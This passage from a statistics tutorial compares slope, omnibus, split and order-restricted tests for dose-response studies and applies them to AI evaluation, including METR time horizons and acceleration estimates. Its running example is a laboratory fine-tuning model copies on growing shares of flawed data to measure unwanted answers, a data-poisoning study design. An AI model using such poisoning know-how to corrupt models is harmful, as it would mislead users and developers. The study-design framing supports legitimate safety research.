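| 48 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Very many | 7.85 | 12.83 | 1.6 | near 0 | near 0 |

The slope test's required λ of 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the large-sample threshold and 0.84 is the extra margin that makes the estimate exceed it 80% of the time. The omnibus test over six levels has five degrees of freedom and requires a λ of 12.83. Because λ is proportional to the number of units, the omnibus test needs about 1.6 times as many units as the slope test in a large study. With three levels, it has two degrees of freedom and requires a λ of 9.63, or about 1.2 times as many units as the slope test.

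The ratio is worse in small studies because each extra mean also uses a degree of freedom that the analysis needs to estimate the noise. With 12 copies, the slope test has about 80% power to detect an effect of 26 points. The omnibus test has 63% power with 18 copies and 84% with 24, so the laboratory would have to train about twice as many copies to match the slope test.

### Objections to the comparison

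The same journal printed letters of reply from several ecologists as *Regression versus ANOVA* (2005). Paul Murtaugh objected that the comparison assumes its conclusion. Cottingham and colleagues gave both models the same R², and if two models explain the same amount of variation, the one with fewer parameters will obviously have more power. In real data the ANOVA model explains at least as much as the line, and sometimes enough more to make up for its extra parameters. Cottingham and colleagues replied that regression has the advantage only when the assumptions of both tests hold, which leaves little to dispute. An equal R² is the right assumption for a straight line, and the size of the advantage is still worth knowing, but it doesn't apply to curved relations.

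Todd Steury and Dennis Murray pointed out that R² rises when the doses are further apart, so two designs with different dose levels rarely have the same R², even if the underlying relation is the same. It is therefore misleading to claim that the number of levels doesn't affect the power of regression. The authors they criticized conceded this. Holding R² fixed is sound when comparing different analyses of one data set, but not when choosing between designs.

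Peter Petraitis objected to how Cottingham and colleagues count degrees of freedom. With six levels and 24 units, they leave 22 degrees of freedom for the noise. Petraitis would allow only four, because he measures the noise by how far the six level means scatter around the line. He called their approach a case of Hurlbert's sacrificial pseudoreplication. Cottingham and colleagues answered that the units at each level are independent, not subsamples of one unit.

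They are right if each unit received its dose independently, but that condition is easy to break in AI experiments. Suppose the laboratory assembles one data set for each dose and trains both copies on it. If the flaws in the 40% data set are unusually harmful, both copies at that dose will score badly. The data sets are then the units, and there are only six. Petraitis's test would be the right one, and even if the data sets hardly differed, its power to detect an effect of 26 points would be about 63% instead of 79%. The laboratory can avoid the problem by drawing a new random data set for every copy, which usually takes few resources compared with the training.

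### What a low-high split costs

Cutting a continuous variable into two classes is called dichotomization, and a cut at the middle value is a median split. Its cost follows from two formulas. The precision of an estimated slope (one divided by its variance) is

n × Var(x) / σ²

where n is the number of units and Var(x) is the variance of their doses. A median split compares two groups of n/2 units whose average doses differ by D. Dividing the difference in outcomes by D also gives an estimate of the slope, with a precision of

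n × D² / 4σ²

The split therefore keeps a share D²/(4Var(x)) of the information, where D is the difference between the two halves' mean doses. If the doses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12 and the halves average 1/4 and 3/4, so D is 1/2 and the share is (1/4) / (4/12), or 75%. If the doses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the halves average −0.80 and 0.80 and the share is 2/π, or 64%, so the split loses about as much information as discarding 36% of the units.

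Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third and the Lower Quarter or Third*, suggest a less wasteful comparison that leaves out the middle of the range.

| Comparison | Information kept, evenly spread doses | Information kept, bell-shaped doses |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 100% | 100% |
| Top third against bottom third | 89% | 79% |
| Upper half against lower half | 75% | 64% |

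Ignoring the middle third of the data improves the comparison because those units add almost nothing to the contrast between high and low doses, and including them pulls the two group averages together. For bell-shaped doses, keeping 27% of the units at each end is best and raises the share of information kept to 81%. In the laboratory's design, the split into halves keeps 77% of the information, and comparing the top two doses with the bottom two keeps 91%.

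Gelman and Park intended the method as a supplement to regression, for explaining results to general readers. It is a poor fit for a study with twelve expensive units because it would ignore four of them. Gelman and Park note that with seven data points they would show all seven and the regression line. Gelman repeats in *Beyond the median split* (2015) that keeping the continuous values is most efficient.

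Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much power is lost by splitting a continuous variable into two groups. For normally distributed variables, a split at the mean multiplies the correlation with the outcome by 0.798. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, power falls from 78% to 57%, the same as with 50 cases and no split. To reach 80% power, a researcher needs 84 cases without the split and 133 with it. Splitting away from the mean loses more information. A split one standard deviation above the mean, which researchers often choose to isolate clear-cut cases, keeps only 44% of the explained variance.

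In a simulated sample of 50 reported by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, a median split reduced the correlation from 0.30 (p = 0.03) to 0.21 (p = 0.15). But a split can also make a result look stronger by chance. In their simulations with 50 cases, the correlation was higher after the split in 24% of samples when the true correlation was 0.30, and in 41% when it was 0.10. A larger effect after splitting is therefore not evidence that the variable consists of two classes.

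The standard percentages understate the loss in small studies. The formulas above use the same σ² for every analysis, but a split adds the effect of dose differences within each group to the noise, and it adds more when the relation is stronger. Gary McClelland made a related point about extreme groups in a critique that Gelman (2015) published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*, but he considered the difference trivial for most social science, where correlations are usually below 0.5. The difference matters more in a twelve-unit study, which can reliably detect only strong relations. An effect of 26 points in the laboratory's design corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. With the extra noise and few degrees of freedom, the split needs a λ of about 16 instead of 9.7 to reach 80% power, so it keeps about 61% of the information rather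 than 77%.

### Choosing the cut and splitting two variables

A split also requires choosing where to cut. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, warn against using the data to choose the cut. Some medical researchers try every possible cut and report the one with the smallest p-value as "optimal". According to Royston and colleagues, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to between 25 and 50% and exaggerates the difference between the groups. In their data from a trial with 207 liver patients, the "optimal" age cut for predicting survival was 45 years in a simple analysis and 65 after adjusting for other variables. With six doses there are only five places to cut, so the inflation would be smaller, but a laboratory should still fix the cut before it sees the outcomes.

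Splitting at the median avoids the search for a cutpoint but makes studies hard to compare, because each sample has its own median. Royston and colleagues cite a review that found 19 different cutpoints in the literature for a single measurement in breast cancer.

Skewed doses do not justify a median split either. If most doses are low and a few are very high, as in an exponential distribution, the split keeps only 48% of the information. A contributor to East Carolina University's *Dichot Not*, a collection of comments on the practice, cites work in which Irwin and McClelland reach the same conclusion about skewed variables.

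Splitting two correlated variables at their medians can produce effects that don't exist. This matters for studies of existing models, in which the number of parameters and the amount of training data tend to rise together. Suppose the two are bell-shaped (after taking logarithms) with a correlation of 0.5, and only size affects the outcome. Median splits reduce the correlation between them to 0.33, so the analysis can no longer fully separate their effects. By McClelland's formula, the estimated effect of training data is then one fifth as large as that of size. MacCallum and colleagues constructed a sample of 100 in which regression gave the second variable a coefficient of exactly zero. After median splits of both variables, its effect was significant, with a p-value of 0.02. A larger sample would make such a false result more certain. If the laboratory assigns model size and the amount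 of training data independently of each other, the correlation is zero and this problem disappears.

### The smallest p-value a design can reach

With very few units, some analyses cannot produce a significant result. This is easiest to see with an exact permutation test, which assumes that the dose has no effect, so every assignment of the observed outcomes to the doses was equally likely. The test counts the assignments that give a pattern at least as extreme as the real one.

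With three clean copies and three flawed ones, there are 20 ways to choose which three outcomes belong to the flawed copies. If all three flawed copies score worse than all three clean ones, only the reverse arrangement is as extreme. The smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, however large the effect.

Suppose the laboratory trains the six copies at six different doses and tests the rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the outcomes matches the order of the doses. If the outcomes rise at every step, only the complete reversal is equally extreme among the 720 possible orders, so the p-value is 2/720, or about 0.003. Even if the outcomes are swapped within two separate pairs of neighboring doses, the p-value is only 0.033.

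| Design | Test | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies against 3 | Difference between groups | 0.10 |
| 4 copies against 4 | Difference between groups | 0.029 |
| 3 doses with 2 copies each | Omnibus test | 0.067 |
| 3 doses with 2 copies each | Trend test | 0.022 |
| 4 doses with 1 copy each | Rank correlation | 0.083 |
| 6 doses with 1 copy each | Rank correlation | 0.003 |

The two rows for three doses describe the same six copies. The omnibus test has a higher minimum because it ignores the order of the doses. Under this test, a result where the middle dose gave the worst outcomes could be just as extreme as a steady rise. With one copy at each of six doses, the omnibus test isn't possible because no two copies share a dose, which leaves no way to estimate the noise.

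An ordinary t-test on three copies against three can give a p-value below 0.05, but only by assuming that the outcomes follow a bell curve, which six values are too few to check. A low minimum p-value also doesn't guarantee power. Six copies at six doses can reach 0.003, but they rarely will if the effect is weak and the outcomes are noisy.

### Reasons to compare groups

Some doses have no natural order or spacing. If the laboratory compares three kinds of flawed data (insecure code, bad medical advice and false history), there is no line to fit, and ANOVA is the only one of these analyses that makes sense.

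The main argument for comparing groups when doses are ordered is that the comparison does not assume any shape for the relation. An omnibus test can detect any pattern among the means, whereas a slope test has little power if the outcome rises and then falls. Fitting a line also uses all twelve copies to estimate the outcome at every dose. This is efficient if the relation is a straight line, but the estimate at 20% then depends partly on copies trained at 100%. If a developer has to decide whether 20% flawed data is acceptable, a direct comparison of copies at 0% and 20% is more convincing, although it requires more copies at those doses.

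Group comparisons are also easier to explain. Readers can understand "Copies trained on mostly flawed data gave 11 points more unwanted answers" without knowing regression. But McClelland points out that a researcher can report a slope in the same way. The high doses in the example average 80% and the low doses 20%, so the predicted difference between the groups is 0.6 times the effect of the full range, or 10.8 points if the effect is 18. The standard error of this difference is 5.1 points when calculated from the slope and at least 5.8 when calculated from the two group means.

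The argument from poor measurement is weaker than it looks. Suppose that instead of training its own copies, the laboratory studies existing models and estimates the share of flawed data in each from a sample. Such errors in the dose flatten the slope, as Cottingham and colleagues warn, because they spread the measured doses out without changing the outcomes. On average, the estimated slope is the true one multiplied by

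Var(true dose) / (Var(true dose) + Var(error))

If the true shares have a standard deviation of 34 points and the errors one of 17, this factor is 0.8, and a true effect of 18 points will look like 14.4. Grouping the models doesn't fix this, because some will be put in the wrong group, which also shrinks the difference between groups. Royston and colleagues reject the claim that splitting an imprecise measurement into groups makes it more reliable, since splitting lowers its correlation with the true values. Grouping helps only if a model's group is known more reliably than its share, for example when a record shows whether a developer filtered the data but not how much was left.

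Errors in the dose are less harmful when the laboratory sets the dose itself. If it aims for 40% flawed data and gets 37% or 43%, the deviations don't depend on the target. Statisticians call this Berkson error. When the relation is a straight line, it adds some noise but doesn't flatten the slope. A deviation of 3 points in the dose would change the outcome by about half a point, which is negligible next to a spread of 10.

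A more serious concern is that a single unit can strongly affect the slope. Gelman and Park point out that a least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of units, with each pair weighted by the squared distance between its doses. A pair at 0% and 100% therefore counts 25 times as much as a pair at 40% and 60%. In the laboratory's design, pairs that include any of the four copies at the ends of the range have 81% of the total weight. If an unlucky seed makes a copy at 100% score 28 points too high, the estimated effect of the full range rises by 10 points, compared with 2 points for the same error at 60%.

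With evenly spaced doses, a low-high split offers little protection against an error in a single copy. An error of 28 points in any copy of the high group changes the difference between the groups by 4.7 points, which corresponds to 7.8 points over the full range. A single error is much more dangerous when the doses are uneven. Suppose eleven copies have doses of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10%, and the twelfth has a dose of 100%. The twelfth copy's leverage, the share of its fitted value that comes from its own outcome, is 0.99. The line will pass almost exactly through that copy whatever it scores, so the copy won't look like an outlier in a plot of the distances from the line.

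The laboratory can check whether the slope depends on a single copy by refitting the line twelve times, leaving out a different copy each time. If the slope vanishes when one copy is left out, the result mostly reflects that copy and is very weak evidence about the dose. For doses that span several orders of magnitude, such as compute budgets, using the logarithm of the dose often spreads the leverage more evenly, if a straight line is plausible on that scale.

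## How curves, thresholds and plateaus change the comparison

A slope test measures only a steady rise or fall. But flawed training data might do most of their harm by the time they make up 20% of the data set, or none until they make up all of it. In either case, a straight line describes only part of the differences between doses, and the slope test misses the rest.

### The share a line captures

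Write m₁ to m₆ for the true mean outcomes at the six doses and m̄ for their average. The best straight line through these means accounts for a share r² of the differences between them:

r² = (Σ dᵢmᵢ)² / (Σ dᵢ² × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²)

where dᵢ is the distance of a dose from the average dose. Unlike the R² of the earlier power calculations, this r² involves no noise. It describes only the shape of the true relation.

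The noncentrality λ splits in the same proportion. The slope test receives r²λ, while the omnibus test receives all of λ. Because they need 7.85 and 12.83 for 80% power in a large study with six levels, the slope test requires fewer units if

r² > 7.85 / 12.83 = 0.61

The bar is 0.82 with three levels and 0.50 with ten.

Suppose the rate of unwanted answers stays at 12% up to a dose of 80% and jumps to 30% at 100%. The six doses lie between −2.5 and 2.5 steps from the average dose, and the squares of these distances add up to 17.5. The six means average 15%, so their squared distances from that average add up to 5 × 3² + 15² = 270. The common 12% cancels out of Σ dᵢmᵢ, which leaves 2.5 × 18 = 45. Therefore r² = 45² / (17.5 × 270) = 0.43, and the omnibus test has more power.

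The table gives the same calculation for other shapes. The power column assumes a large study in which the omnibus test has 80% power.

| True shape over six equally spaced doses | r² | Power of the slope test | Slope or omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 95% | Slope |
| Plateau (each step halves the remaining gap) | 0.82 | 90% | Slope |
| Step in the middle | 0.77 | 88% | Slope |
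| Step between the second and third dose | 0.69 | 84% | Slope |
| Step at the last dose only | 0.43 | 65% | Omnibus |
| Rise to the fourth dose, then a fall at the same pace | 0.21 | 38% | Omnibus |
| Symmetric rise and fall | 0 | 5% | Omnibus |

A curve and its mirror image have the same r². An effect whose increments double at every step has an r² of 0.82, like the plateau, and a step right after the first dose has an r² of 0.43, like a step at the last one. So the slope test still works with a good deal of curvature as long as the outcome keeps moving in one direction. It fails when only the lowest or highest dose differs from the rest, or when the effect reverses direction. The slope test's 5% in the last row is just its false-alarm rate, so a flat slope would be no evidence against a hump.

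The low-high split also uses one degree of freedom, so it has more power than the slope test whenever it captures a larger share of the differences. It captures all of them when the step is in the middle, but only 77% for a straight line, 57% for the plateau and 20% for a step at the last dose. A laboratory that expects a threshold but doesn't know where it lies is usually better off with the slope test.

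### Curvature and noise in a small study

With few units, the result of a slope test depends on how the test estimates noise. Ordinary regression uses the distances between the outcomes and the fitted line, so any curvature in the true relation inflates the noise estimate. A linear contrast instead uses only the scatter between copies at the same dose. It tests for one chosen pattern by taking a weighted sum of the mean outcomes at each dose.

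With twelve copies at six doses, the linear contrast has six degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. It needs a noncentrality parameter of about 11.4 for 80% power, compared with 30 for the omnibus test, so it has more power when r² exceeds 0.38. This cutoff rises to 0.52 with 24 copies and 0.57 with 48. For ordinary regression, the cutoff stays near 0.6 even with twelve copies, because the misfit of the line cancels the advantage of the extra degrees of freedom.

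If the response jumps by 42 points at the last dose and the spread among copies is 10 points, the omnibus test has 80% power, ordinary regression about 50% and the linear contrast about 85%. If the relation is straight, the contrast can detect an effect of 28 to 29 points with 80% power, compared with 26 for ordinary regression. This small loss of sensitivity seems acceptable in return for protection against curvature, although the contrast requires replicates.

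Replicates also allow a lack-of-fit test, which checks whether the means deviate from the line by more than noise would explain. If a laboratory reports the slope when this test is not significant and switches to the omnibus test when it is, it has two chances of a false alarm. When the dose has no effect, this procedure produces a significant result in about 8% of large studies instead of 5%.

### Rescaling the dose

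When a straight line fits badly, the laboratory can change the scale of the dose, fit a curve or use a test that assumes less about the shape. These options differ in how many parameters they use to model the dose's effect.

| Method | Parameters for the dose, beyond the baseline |
|---|---|
| Line, or line on a log scale | 1 |
| Emax curve | 2 |
| Logistic curve with unknown floor and ceiling | 3 |
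| Two separate lines | 3, plus the breakpoint |
| Order-restricted test over six levels | Up to 5, none of them a decrease |
| Omnibus test over six levels | 5 |

A log scale requires nothing extra if the laboratory chooses it in advance. It suits compute budgets and task lengths, where each doubling may matter about equally. But the share of flawed data can be zero, which has no logarithm, so the laboratory would first have to add a constant.

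Replacing the dose in percent with log(dose + 10) raises r² for the plateau from 0.82 to 0.99. If the true relation is a straight line, r² falls only from 1.00 to 0.89, so the log scale is a good precaution against a plateau. It is a bad choice if the effect accelerates. When the increments double at every step, r² falls from 0.82 to 0.55, which is below the required minimum.

### Emax and logistic curves

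The Emax curve comes from pharmacology and describes an effect that levels off:

y = E₀ + Emax × x / (ED₅₀ + x)

E₀ is the outcome at dose zero, Emax is the largest possible change, and ED₅₀ is the dose that produces half of that change. With E₀ = 12, Emax = 21.6 and ED₅₀ = 20, the rate of unwanted answers rises from 12% to 22.8% at the first dose step, then more and more slowly to 30% at a dose of 100%.

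A logistic curve is S-shaped and has a floor, a ceiling, a midpoint x₅₀ and a steepness k:

y = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₅₀)))

A very steep logistic curve is almost a step, so it can describe a threshold without forcing the change to happen all at once. If the floor and ceiling are known, for instance 0 and 100%, only the midpoint and steepness have to be estimated, and the curve has two parameters, as a straight line does. If both ends are unknown, the curve has four parameters, and twelve copies leave eight degrees of freedom.

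Losing a few degrees of freedom does less harm than having too few doses near the bend of the curve. If ED₅₀ is 5%, the outcome has already reached 80% of its maximum change at the first dose above zero. Very different values of ED₅₀ then fit the data about equally well, although the plateau may be clear.

The usual significance threshold is too lenient for testing these curves when ED₅₀ is estimated from the data. If the dose has no effect, Emax is zero and every value of ED₅₀ fits equally well, so the computer will choose the value that best matches the noise. The laboratory can avoid this by fixing ED₅₀ before the study, or by using a permutation test that shuffles the doses among the copies and refits the whole curve, including ED₅₀, for each shuffle.

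### Choosing the shape after seeing the data

The same problem arises when a person chooses the shape. A laboratory might plot the results, try a line, an early plateau and a late acceleration, and report the one that fits best. These shapes are similar, so the three tests often agree, but in a large study of a dose with no effect, at least one test is significant about 9% of the time.

The false-positive rate rises much further when the laboratory has more freedom to choose the pattern. With six levels, a pattern tailored entirely to the observed means captures everything the omnibus test captures, but the laboratory would compare it with the threshold for a single degree of freedom and find a "significant" pattern in 57% of studies of a dose with no effect. Nobody does exactly this, but choosing a cut, a curve and a scale after looking at the plot is a milder version of it. The resulting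 p-value doesn't account for the shapes the laboratory would have chosen if the points had fallen differently.

MCP-Mod, which Frank Bretz, José Pinheiro and Michael Branson proposed in 2005 for dose-finding trials of drugs, lets researchers consider several shapes without this inflation. Before the study, researchers list candidate shapes and guess parameters such as ED₅₀. For each candidate, they calculate the contrast that detects it best. After the study, they compare the largest test statistic with a threshold that accounts for the number of candidates and the correlations between the statistics. If the largest statistic exceeds the threshold, they fit the corresponding curve, estimating its parameters from the data, and use it to find the dose that produces a given effect.

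The adjustment is small because the candidate shapes resemble each other. For the line, plateau and acceleration, the large-sample threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.2 standard errors. If one of the three is the true shape, the test needs a λ of at most about 9.4, which means at most about one fifth more units than a slope test on a true line. The omnibus test needs 63% more than that slope test. The test with candidate shapes is therefore a strong choice for a laboratory that expects a steady direction but not a particular curve.

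### Tests that assume only an order

Sometimes a laboratory is confident that adding more flawed data can't make a model behave better, but doesn't know how the harm grows with the dose. Isotonic regression assumes only that the harm never decreases as the dose rises. It estimates a mean for each dose and averages the means of neighboring doses wherever the observed means fall. If the observed rates of bad behavior at six increasing doses are 12, 16, 14, 20, 25 and 24%, the fitted rates are 12, 15, 15, 20, 24.5 and 24.5%.

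An order-restricted test then checks whether the fitted means differ. With six equally sized groups in a large study, its statistic must exceed about 5.5 for significance, compared with 11.1 for the omnibus test, because noise seldom produces a consistent rise. Williams's test, which D. A. Williams published in 1971, is a variant for studies with an untreated control group. It compares the fitted mean at the highest dose with the control, and if the difference is significant, it moves down one dose at a time. The lowest dose that still differs shows how much flawed data it takes to cause detectable harm.

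These tests can detect a step at any dose, but the laboratory has to commit to a direction beforehand, and the tests cannot detect an effect in the opposite direction. If a small share of flawed data might make a model more careful, the assumption about direction is wrong and the averaging would hide the dip.

### Testing for a U shape

Researchers usually test for a U shape, or an inverted one, by adding a squared term to the regression and checking whether it is significant. But the term can also be significant when a curve flattens without ever turning. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) shows that under realistic conditions this test can have a false-positive rate of 100%, for example when it classifies y = log(x) as U-shaped. Data Colada, the blog that published *Two-lines*, later raised the same objection to a paper that fitted a quadratic curve to creativity and the degree of AI involvement.

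Simonsohn's alternative is to fit one line to the low doses and another to the high doses. The relation counts as U-shaped only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. Choosing the breakpoint between the lines is difficult. His "Robin Hood" procedure places it to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one, and this procedure had the most power in his simulations. Splitting at the peak of a fitted quadratic, his and Leif Nelson's original proposal, did worst.

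A commenter on Gelman's blog, under *Noted psychology researchers and methods skeptics Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn write* (2014), objected that the early version of the two-lines test used eight degrees of freedom and left an implausible gap between the lines. He recommended two joined lines, which by his count use four. Simonsohn answers this kind of objection by saying that the lines are meant to estimate the average slope in each region, not to describe the curve. Forcing the lines to meet makes each slope depend on data from the other region and can produce many false positives. Simonsohn seems to be right if the goal is only to prove a reversal, but joined lines or a smooth curve are better for showing readers what the data look like.

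The test has been corrected once, after Yair Heller found a case with a false-positive rate of about 20%, in which the noise was greater in one region than in the other. The correction was to use standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Quent (2021) explores other ways of choosing the breakpoint, such as testing a range of points and correcting for the number of tests. When he looked for the lowest point of a smooth curve, he used only the middle 80% of his simulated data, because the minimum often fell at the ends when there was no real curvature.

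Twelve copies are rarely enough for any of this. Even if the laboratory knows that the turn lies in the middle, the outcome must rise by about 37 points over the first three doses and fall by as much over the last three for both slopes to reach significance in 80% of studies. A contrast matched to the hump would need a rise and fall of about 24 points for the same power. It could show that the middle doses differ from the outer ones, but not that the outcome both rises and falls.

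### METR's time horizon

The best-known dose-response curve in AI evaluation comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The dose is the length of a task, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

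METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. With h for the time horizon, t for the human time and b for the steepness, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

The curve's floor is 0 and its ceiling is 1, so each model has only two parameters. METR runs each model six times on every task, but the unit of analysis is the task because the runs are repeats. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Roughly two thirds of the variance therefore lies between tasks, and six runs on the same task give about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

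METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The slope gives the doubling time, and the unit of analysis is now the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated new horizons for 14 models, 11 of which METR counts as state of the art. The table shows the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

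| Models released since | Old task set | New task set | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

The first row for the new task set uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again. The choice of starting year has large consequences, though it would affect only the noise if horizons grew at a constant rate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. One year of growth from there gives a horizon of 19 hours at the slowest of the new rates and 93 hours at the fastest.

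Choosing a starting year after seeing the data also means choosing the shape of the trend, so the 89-day estimate deserves less trust than one from a prespecified analysis. The intervals don't remove this problem, and they also leave out the variation between models, because METR calculates them by resampling only tasks and runs. However, METR had already raised the possibility of a faster trend in its original report, based on only six data points according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Later models continued the faster trend, which is better evidence for it than any division of the old data.

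Using only the best models can also distort a trend. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, charts the running maximum of METR's estimates across 26 models. A running maximum is more likely to include estimates that noise has pushed upward. The estimates are noisier for recent models, so the latest part of the trend could look steeper than it is.

### Too few long tasks

The noise is greatest for the longest tasks because there are few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. Any errors in these estimated task times tend to flatten the fitted curve.

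Locating the midpoint of a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper bound on its abilities (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Starting from Opus 4.5, the 196-day trend predicts a horizon of about 7 hours for a model released two and a half months later, and the 89-day trend predicts almost 10 hours, so both predictions fall within the interval for Opus 4.6.

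Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in January her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. Although she didn't take the 12 hours literally, by March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that month, so its January estimates are not its latest. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

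METR found that an exponential curve fitted the trend for models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

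### A jump or a steeper slope

In newer work, METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It found that the company's models, measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 and noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

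The change of slope may have come with a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and suggested that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the points quite well, though the jump alone did not. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, so dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same underlying model. If so, the graph has fewer independent units than points. Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

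Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested other measures of progress for a break in trend. It found acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in a fourth, WeirdML V2. It had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which it says limited its power to detect a break. Finding no acceleration there is therefore weak evidence of steady progress.

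*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may show only which model is better, not by how much. This is an objection to all claims about the shape of AI progress, because stretching one part of such a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, or an acceleration into a plateau, without changing the ranking of the models. METR's horizon is less vulnerable because hours have a meaning outside the test, but a doubling from one hour to two need not be the same advance as one from eight to sixteen. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

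### Spending as a dose

METR has also studied how much an AI agent achieves as its budget grows. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the experiment, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models started from the same record, worked independently, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup and treated this relationship as a straight line. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent's curve crosses that line, and below that budget the agent is cheaper than human contributors.

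The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus-4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus-4.1 were noise. The horizon depends on the shape of the agent's curve. If the agent's progress levels off at a gain of 1.5%, its horizon can't exceed $3,750, the amount humans would need for the same gain. If Opus-4.8 spent the full $10,000, a straight line from zero to its final gain would imply a cost of about $6,700 for each 1%. The agent would then look more expensive than humans at every budget, including those where it was cheaper.

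With one task and six models, the experiment can show that returns diminish on this problem, but not how they would diminish on other problems. The human line is also uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement.

### Task length in ordinary research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. The study is observational, since nobody assigned task lengths at random, and success also varied with the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

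| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A time horizon like METR's, estimated from these figures, depends on the choice of curve. We can place each class at its midpoint on a log scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw a logistic curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. A straight line through the same points, with success falling by a fixed number of percentage points per doubling of task length, also gives 2.2 hours for October but only 26 minutes for March, so the doubling time is three months.

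Both curves pass exactly through the data, because two classes leave no degrees of freedom for checking the shape. They give similar horizons for October, when success on the shorter tasks was already close to 50%, but different ones for March, when the horizon lies far outside the observed range. Success rates for tasks of 15 minutes to two hours would show which curve is more accurate.

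## Choosing dose levels and the number of replicates

So far the laboratory has had two copies at each of six evenly spaced doses, but before training it can choose both the doses and the number of copies at each. McClelland (1997) observed that textbooks on experimental design gave psychologists little advice on either choice, and that the advice usually came from experience rather than statistical principles. For a straight line, the principle can be written as one formula.

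### How the spread of doses determines precision

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes,

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is a copy's dose, x̄ the average dose and yᵢ the outcome. The outcomes are independent and each has variance σ², so the variance of the sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

variance of b = σ² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = σ² / (n × Var(x))

The laboratory can't do much to reduce σ², and each increase in n requires another copy, but it can increase Var(x) without adding copies by moving the doses farther apart. If the doses run from 0 to 1, Var(x) is largest when half the copies are at each end. Each dose is then 1/2 from the average, so the variance is 1/4. The variance is 0.117 with six evenly spaced levels and 1/12 with doses spread uniformly over the range. Six copies at each extreme therefore give 2.1 times as much information about the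 slope as two copies at each of six doses, and three times as much as twelve copies spread uniformly.

That is why the first design could detect an effect of 18 points with 80% power and the second only one of 26.

The range of doses matters even more than how they are arranged within it. If the response is linear and the laboratory stopped at 50% flawed data instead of 100%, the effect would be half as large and detecting it would take four times as many copies. But a wider range is useful only if the same process operates throughout. A model trained on nothing but flawed data might lose the ability to answer coherently, and the rate of unwanted answers would then measure something else.

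### Two extremes and any steady rise

The two-extremes design doesn't need a straight-line relationship between dose and outcome to detect an effect. Suppose only that the average outcome never falls as the dose rises, and that the noise is the same at every dose. Let D be the difference between the true means at the two extremes. All the other means must lie between these two.

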